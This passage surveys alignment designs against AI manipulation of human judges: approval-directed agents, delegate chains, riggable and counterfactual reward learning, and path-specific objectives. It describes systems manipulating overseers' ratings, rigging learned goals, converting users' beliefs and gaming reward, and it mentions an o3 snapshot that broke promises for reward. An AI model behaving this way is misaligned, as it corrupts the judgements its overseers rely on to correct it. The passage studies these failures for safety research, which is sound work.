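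Hibbard introduced the design in a conference paper, *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*, where he says he cannot prove that it avoids all unintended behaviour. He argues that nearly everyone would give human extinction close to the lowest score, so the system would not cause it. This argument works for disasters that people recognise when they see them, but it is weaker for a gradual change in what people want, which many judges might not mind.

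### An agent that seeks approval for each action

Christiano's approval-directed agent, Arthur, estimates how his overseer, Hugh, would rate each available action after considering it at length, and takes the one with the highest expected rating. He doesn't need to score whole futures. Christiano argues on Arbital that such an agent fails gracefully. If Hugh is too apathetic to think properly, Arthur will act half-heartedly, but he won't aggressively pursue a mistaken goal. The drawback is that Arthur passes up any action that looks good to him but not to Hugh.

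Hugh has to be careful if he rates Arthur's actions with hindsight. In one of Christiano's examples, Arthur thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that a bridge will collapse, and believes that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to whichever action is in fact best and 0 to the others, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99 and turning back 0.01, so Arthur drives. Christiano suggests that Hugh should penalise risky behaviour, or deduct very little for excessive caution. If turning back from a safe bridge earned 0.996, for instance, Arthur would turn back.

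Christiano says that Arthur will not try to manipulate Hugh's ratings in the version that learns from ratings entered retroactively. He contrasts Arthur with AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximises its total reward over time and so would gain from making Hugh more generous tomorrow. Arthur considers only the rating of his present action. Christiano adds that Arthur's prediction depends on what he expects himself to do, since his behaviour affects what Hugh later says. This suggests that Arthur makes one forecast of the later Hugh and uses it to compare all his options.

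This matters when Bob takes Hugh's place. If Arthur expects to leave Bob alone, he forecasts natural Bob's ratings and leaves him alone. If he expects to convert Bob before the ratings come in, he forecasts influenced Bob's ratings and converts him. Either way, his expectation comes true because he acts on it. Arthur has no reason to move from the first expectation to the second, which supports Christiano's claim, but he also has no reason to move back.

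The protection disappears if Arthur instead predicts how Bob would rate each action after experiencing it. This is the rule of predicted later judgement, which converts Bob. If Bob mostly rates what Arthur has done, a model trained on his ratings will learn to predict these later ratings. Decoupled approval avoids part of the problem by asking for ratings of actions the system didn't take.

In Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction*, Christiano accepts that training a system to care about ratings gives it a reason to manipulate them. He argues that with approval direction, the system has this reason only when a person looks at a proposed action, not when the system carries it out. But the system could still learn to propose actions that distort the judgement of anyone who sees them. Christiano notes that some researchers consider this a deal-breaker. Training also requires actual ratings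 from people, so Hugh's long reflection shrinks to perhaps a week of work with the help of existing AI systems. Christiano doesn't know whether that would be enough for Hugh to understand what he is rating.

If developers trained Arthur on the total of his ratings over a long task, he would again have a reason to influence Hugh early on. MONA prevents this by training each step on its own score, but the trained system still might not have the aim its developers intended. Christiano worried about searches that treat possible agents as black boxes and select those that behave well in tests, because an agent that earns approval in tests might not seek it elsewhere. He thought such a search was unlikely to produce human-level AI, but modern reinforcement learning resembles it fairly closely. The late snapshot of o3 that broke its promises when it believed this would be rewarded is the kind of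 result he feared. His claim about manipulation is plausible for Arthur as he defines him, but it doesn't apply to every system trained on ratings.

### A chain of slightly wiser selves

A week of thought may be enough to judge an action, but not a distant future full of things nobody yet understands. In an appendix to the ELK report, Christiano and colleagues sketch a way to divide that judgement into small steps. Today's Alice looks at the people she could be tomorrow in the futures the AI is considering, and picks the one she most wants as her delegate to decide for her. She might prefer an Alice who has eaten to one who has missed a meal. The AI then predicts whom that delegate would pick, whom the next one would pick, and so on. After a very long chain, it chooses today's action by predicting how much the last delegate would like each option.

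Each delegate only has to judge about a day's events, but the last one may have learned things that today's Alice couldn't follow. If Alice were about to die, or thought someone else was wiser, she could delegate to another person.

The scheme separates the person who evaluates a future from the people who live in it, so making those people easy to satisfy doesn't improve the evaluation. Manipulation could still occur at the links of the chain, because the AI answers only plain questions and cannot tell today's Alice that a clever conversation has altered tomorrow's values. The report relies on averaging over possible selves to counter this, as with the paperclip advertisement.

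Small mistakes could also add up. If each daily choice had a one in a thousand chance of sending the chain permanently wrong, the chain would have a 69 per cent chance of surviving a year and less than a 3 per cent chance of surviving ten. Christiano and colleagues reply that ordinary life carries the same risk, since people's choices today always affect who will be choosing tomorrow. This is a good answer if the AI offers Alice roughly the range of tomorrows she would have had anyway, but it is less reassuring if the AI can offer thousands of unfamiliar ones, because she would have more ways to choose badly.

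They don't expect an AI to predict the thoughts of distant delegates in any detail. The AI would mainly keep people safe and gather resources for them to use once they had decided what they wanted. This assumes that keeping people safe is fairly easy and that they are willing to wait. A delegate who has to compare her own world with another may also be biased, since she will never exist if the AI brings about the other one. The report offers the chain as an illustration and leaves many details open, including whether an AI could answer all the method's questions about alternative futures.

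### Learning a goal without steering it

When a system learns its goal from people while already acting on it, it may be able to influence what it learns. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, define two ways in which this can happen. Let $P(h\mid\pi)$ be the probability that policy $\pi$ leads to the history of events $h$, and let $e(h)$ be the average reward function that the system would learn from that history. The learning process is *unriggable* if

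$$\sum_h P(h\mid\pi)\,e(h)$$

is the same for every policy, and this also holds from any later point onwards. Otherwise it is *riggable*, which means that the system can push its expected goal in a direction it prefers. The process is *uninfluenceable* if facts about the world settle how likely each goal is to be the right one, so that the system's actions can only reveal those facts. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but some unriggable ones are influenceable.

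The main example is a child who will adopt whichever career a parent recommends. Becoming a banker earns a reward of 10 if banking is the child's goal, and becoming a doctor earns 1 if medicine is the goal. If the parents agree but the child doesn't know what they think, asking either one only reveals the answer, so the process is uninfluenceable. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose a goal by choosing whom to ask, so the process is riggable.

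In the second case, the child will even give up some reward to get the easier goal. If asking the mother reduces the reward by 1, the child still gets 10 − 1 = 9, compared with 1 for asking the father. Yet under either goal taken alone, the child would get 1 more by asking the father. Armstrong and colleagues prove that every riggable process can lead to this kind of waste if one relabels its reward functions suitably.

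A system can still exploit an unriggable process. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a program plays white or black at chess, and the program normally earns a reward if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can arrange to earn the reward if the other side wins instead. White and black are each still 50 per cent likely to be the side whose victory earns the reward, so the average goal hasn't changed. But the program will make the swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

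The remedy is to use a goal from a world in which the system did not interfere. Armstrong and colleagues imagine telling a new system to maximise whatever reward somebody puts in an envelope an hour from now. The system could write that reward itself. If they instead tell it to maximise the reward somebody *would have* written had they never switched it on, it can still write a message, but the message contains no information about what would have been in the envelope. The same construction works for any default policy $\pi_0$. In each possible world, the system works out which goals it would have learned by following $\pi_0$, then pursues those goals by whatever policy is best.

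The researchers tested this on a grid of 12 squares with a pile of money, a stethoscope and two parents. Every move carried a penalty of 0.1. The default policy was to walk to the mother, so they counted her answer as correct.

| What the parents would say | Ordinary learner | True score | Counterfactual learner | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor"; the learner knows this | Walks to the mother to hear "banker", then takes the money | 9.5 | Takes the money at once | 9.9 |
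| Both "doctor"; the learner knows this | Asks nobody and takes the money | −0.1 | Takes the stethoscope | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father, who is nearer | 2.45 | Asks the mother | 5.0 |

The second row is the most worrying case for an assistant. The learner can predict that either parent would say "doctor", but it avoids asking because hearing the answer would commit it to the harder goal.

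A system rewarded for Bob's final satisfaction can rig the result by influencing who Bob becomes. The counterfactual remedy would instead score the system by the judgement of Bob as he would have been without it. This amounts to the natural-shift reward in Carroll and colleagues' comparison, under which the system leaves Bob alone but still turns Derek into a poet. The remedy stops the system from influencing the judgement, but doesn't necessarily stop it from changing the person.

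It also discards what people learn from the system. If Alice's assistant gives her a sound reason to change her diet, the assistant must still follow the wishes of an Alice who never had an assistant and may not know that reason. It must also predict those wishes, which nobody can observe. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. Developers who want to keep correcting a system's goal must therefore accept some risk that the system will influence their corrections.

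### No credit for changing the person

The next design leaves the judge in place but changes how the system calculates the value of an action. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call part of the world *delicate* if the state it should be in is hard to specify and deliberate action can easily harm it. Someone's political beliefs might be an example. An action can raise the score by changing the delicate part or in other ways. A path-specific objective counts only the effects that do not pass through the delicate part.

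Let $U$ be the total score, $Z_a$ the way the delicate part would develop if the system took action $a$, and $Z_{\bar a}$ the way it would develop under a default action $\bar a$. The two objectives are then

$$\text{ordinary:}\;\;\max_a\,\mathbb{E}\big[U(a,Z_a)\big]\qquad\quad\text{path-specific:}\;\;\max_a\,\mathbb{E}\big[U(a,Z_{\bar a})\big]$$

In the second, the system calculates as if the person would develop in the default way regardless of what the system does. Unlike a penalty on preference shifts, this doesn't require anyone to measure how much the system has changed the person's preferences. Designers can take the default from a trusted policy or from a rule about how people usually develop, or they can hold the person's current state fixed.

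In the paper's example, a robot wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 and the short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path, beside a river. An ordinary system pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. A path-specific system calculates as if the person will stay on the path, so it gains nothing by pushing and goes the long way. But if the person falls into the river by accident, the system takes that as given and goes the short way.

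Farquhar and colleagues consider this flexibility useful in many cases, and it avoids one form of lock-in. If Alice gave up her diet for her own reasons, her assistant would follow her new wishes. But if Bob happened to become a conspiracy theorist, a system that held his new state fixed would keep him one. The initial-reward objective can have this effect.

The researchers prove that the objective gives the system no incentive to control the delicate part. The system can still change it as a side effect, so the design also requires the delicate part to be stable, meaning that accidental influence seldom does harm. The researchers compare this to a puzzle box that comes apart if someone presses the right spots but survives clumsy handling. It is unclear whether people's beliefs are stable in this sense.

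A test of the idea used a simulated recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users who clicked on a recommendation became more likely to return, and all users became more interested in whatever the system showed them. Under ordinary training, this gave recommenders an incentive to make users' tastes more predictable. Three path-specific versions slowed the drift in tastes without a meaningful loss of accuracy, and each added less than 15 per cent to the training time. Tastes still drifted because an accurate recommender tends to show users the same subjects repeatedly. Even choosing articles at random caused some drift.

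A path-specific system can also ignore harm that an ordinary system would avoid because it lowers later reward. In the earlier clickbait example, a system that looked two steps ahead started with news because it predicted that clickbait would disillusion the user. If its designers treat the user's trust as delicate, the system will plan as if that trust will last and start with clickbait, which a trusting user rates higher. In their recommender, Farquhar and colleagues protected users' tastes but not their loyalty, so that the system could gain by giving good service. A real system might also win loyalty through flattery. Much therefore depends on what the designers choose to protect, which the paper calls a complicated ethical decision.

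The calculation also requires a causal map and at least partial observation of people's beliefs or tastes. When effects unfold over several steps, experiments alone cannot establish an action's path-specific value, so designers need a simulation or further assumptions. Farquhar and colleagues show that several other designs fit the same framework, including decoupled approval, counterfactual rewards and training against a frozen model of someone's preferences. These designs therefore also depend on side effects being mostly harmless.

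### What each design needs and what researchers have tried

| Design | What it must know | What it gives up | What exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgement by people as they are now | How each person today would score any possible future | Privacy, and values that people acquire between updates | Equations that nobody can compute exactly |
| Approval-directed agent | How the overseer would rate each action after reflection | Good actions that the overseer cannot recognise | Tests of related methods: decoupled approval in a simulated world, MONA on a language model |
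| Chain of delegates | Whom each successive self would choose to trust | Quick decisions about the distant future | An outline |
| Counterfactual learning | What the person would have wanted without the system | What the person learns from the system, and easy correction | A test on a 12-square grid |
| Path-specific objective | What is delicate, and how it would develop by default | The incentive to avoid harming the delicate part, along with the incentive to exploit it | Tests on a small decision problem and a simulated recommender |

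Approval of single steps is the easiest of these methods to use in an assistant today, because people can supply the ratings. Counterfactual learning and path-specific objectives give stronger guarantees in theory. But the researchers tested them in small simulated worlds with known rules, where it was possible to calculate what would have happened without the system's influence. An assistant's developers would have to predict this for Alice, and her later behaviour could not confirm the prediction.

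Work on sycophancy in language models uses a related comparison. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) gives an automated grader a tool for requesting a second answer from the model, with details that reveal what the user thinks removed, so the grader can check whether the model's judgement has changed. This is fairer than penalising all praise, since some praise is deserved. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) proposes training methods that make a model's answers ignore facts about the user that shouldn't affect them. It warns that a reward model may score the same answer differently when the demographic information in the prompt changes, so comparing the scores directly is unreliable.

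These methods limit the user's influence on the model, whereas a path-specific objective gives the model no credit for its influence on the user. A chatbot that offered everyone the same conspiracy theories would do well on tests of the first kind of influence but could still convert Bob. To test for the second kind, researchers would have to track changes in the users as well as the chatbot's answers. They could train one chatbot on its users' later ratings and another on forecasts of what those users would have said without the chatbot, randomly assign people to one of the two, and compare how their wishes develop.
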